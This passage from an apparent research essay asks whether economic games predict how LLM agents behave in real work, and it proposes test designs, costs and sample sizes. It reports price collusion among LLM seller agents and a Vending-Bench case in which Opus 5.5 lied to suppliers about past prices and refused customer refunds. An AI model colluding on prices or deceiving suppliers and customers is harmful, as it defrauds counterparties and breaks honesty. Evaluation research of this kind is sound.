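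One-shot games would also miss much of what keeps such agreements going. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes evidence that models avoid price cuts partly because they expect rivals to retaliate, which requires a later round. The number of sellers also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sellers that valued future profits set prices 36% above the competitive level when there were three of them, 11% above with four and 3% above with five.

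Collusion doesn't always benefit sellers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that sellers made less profit overall when they colluded more often, even though buyers overpaid.

How a model treats competitors can also be a poor guide to how it treats everyone else. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its contests. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, though it faced different rivals. But Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. In one case, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its old distributor's prices. A score for cooperation with competitors would rank Opus 5 above Opus 5.5, and a score for refusing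 to collude would rank them the other way around, but neither would show how Opus 5.5 treated its suppliers.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would score the same models in each of the three games and in a working task structured like it, as in these examples.

| Game | Working task | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | A purchasing agent notices that a supplier has undercharged, and its employer has left such errors to its discretion | How often it reports the error, and how much it repays |
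| Ultimatum | An agent negotiates a contract with a supplier that can walk away | The share of the gains it offers, failed deals and false statements |
| Chicken | Two agents need the same server, and neither can finish if both insist on using it | Who gives way, and whether either sabotages the other |

The instructions in each task would have to state what the principal wants, since giving away someone else's money can be a breach of duty. Researchers should also separate skill from willingness, for instance by telling the negotiating agent the supplier's lowest acceptable price in some versions. Recording what happens to customers and other outsiders would show when cooperation between the agents harms those people.

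Testing each game against one working task isn't enough, because a model might report a billing error but hide a product defect. Testing it in several contexts, with different employers and system prompts, would show how well a game score predicts behavior at work.

Some of the tasks should involve real resources. In Anthropic's *project deal*, agents traded things that people actually owned, and the owners then met to swap them. The market ran in four parallel versions, two using only Opus models and two mixing Opus with Haiku. Researchers could adapt this format by scoring each model as a proposer in the ultimatum game, then recording how it divides the gains from real trades. With real goods, the model's instructions and messages come from an actual transaction instead of an imitation of one, though this doesn't guarantee that the model cares about the outcome.

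Both the games and the tasks need to be repeated in fresh conversations, because a noisy measure of either would hide a real link between them. Repeating long tasks can be expensive. A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs about $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 20 runs with Astra would cost about $16,000. Shorter tasks would make it easier to test more models.

The number of models limits which correlations the test could detect. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. They would need about 400 to detect a correlation of 0.14, the average between games and field behaviour in humans. Versions of the same model are also too alike to count as fully independent. A realistic comparison could therefore detect the strong link a buyer would need, but could easily miss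 a weak one.

Researchers should publish their predictions before they collect the data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models which took more from the common pool wrote better reports because they produced more output at each stage. They may be right, but someone could have explained the opposite result just as easily by saying that greedy models waste the budget. A useful prediction would include the game, the task, and the direction and minimum size of the link. For example, researchers might predict that dictator giving will correlate at 0.4 or more with reporting suppliers' errors, and more weakly with yielding access to a server.

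Researchers could then estimate the link between game scores and behaviour in working tasks using some developers' models, and use it to forecast how other developers' models behave. The game is useful only if this forecast is more accurate than one based on general ability or on asking each model what it would do, since that information is easier to get.

Researchers could also test whether the games predict behavior at work by changing the prompt, which doesn't require more models. Suppose an operator's instruction to cut costs lowers a model's giving in the dictator game from 50% to 20%. If what the game measures carries over to work, the same instruction should also make the model less likely to tell a supplier about an undercharge.
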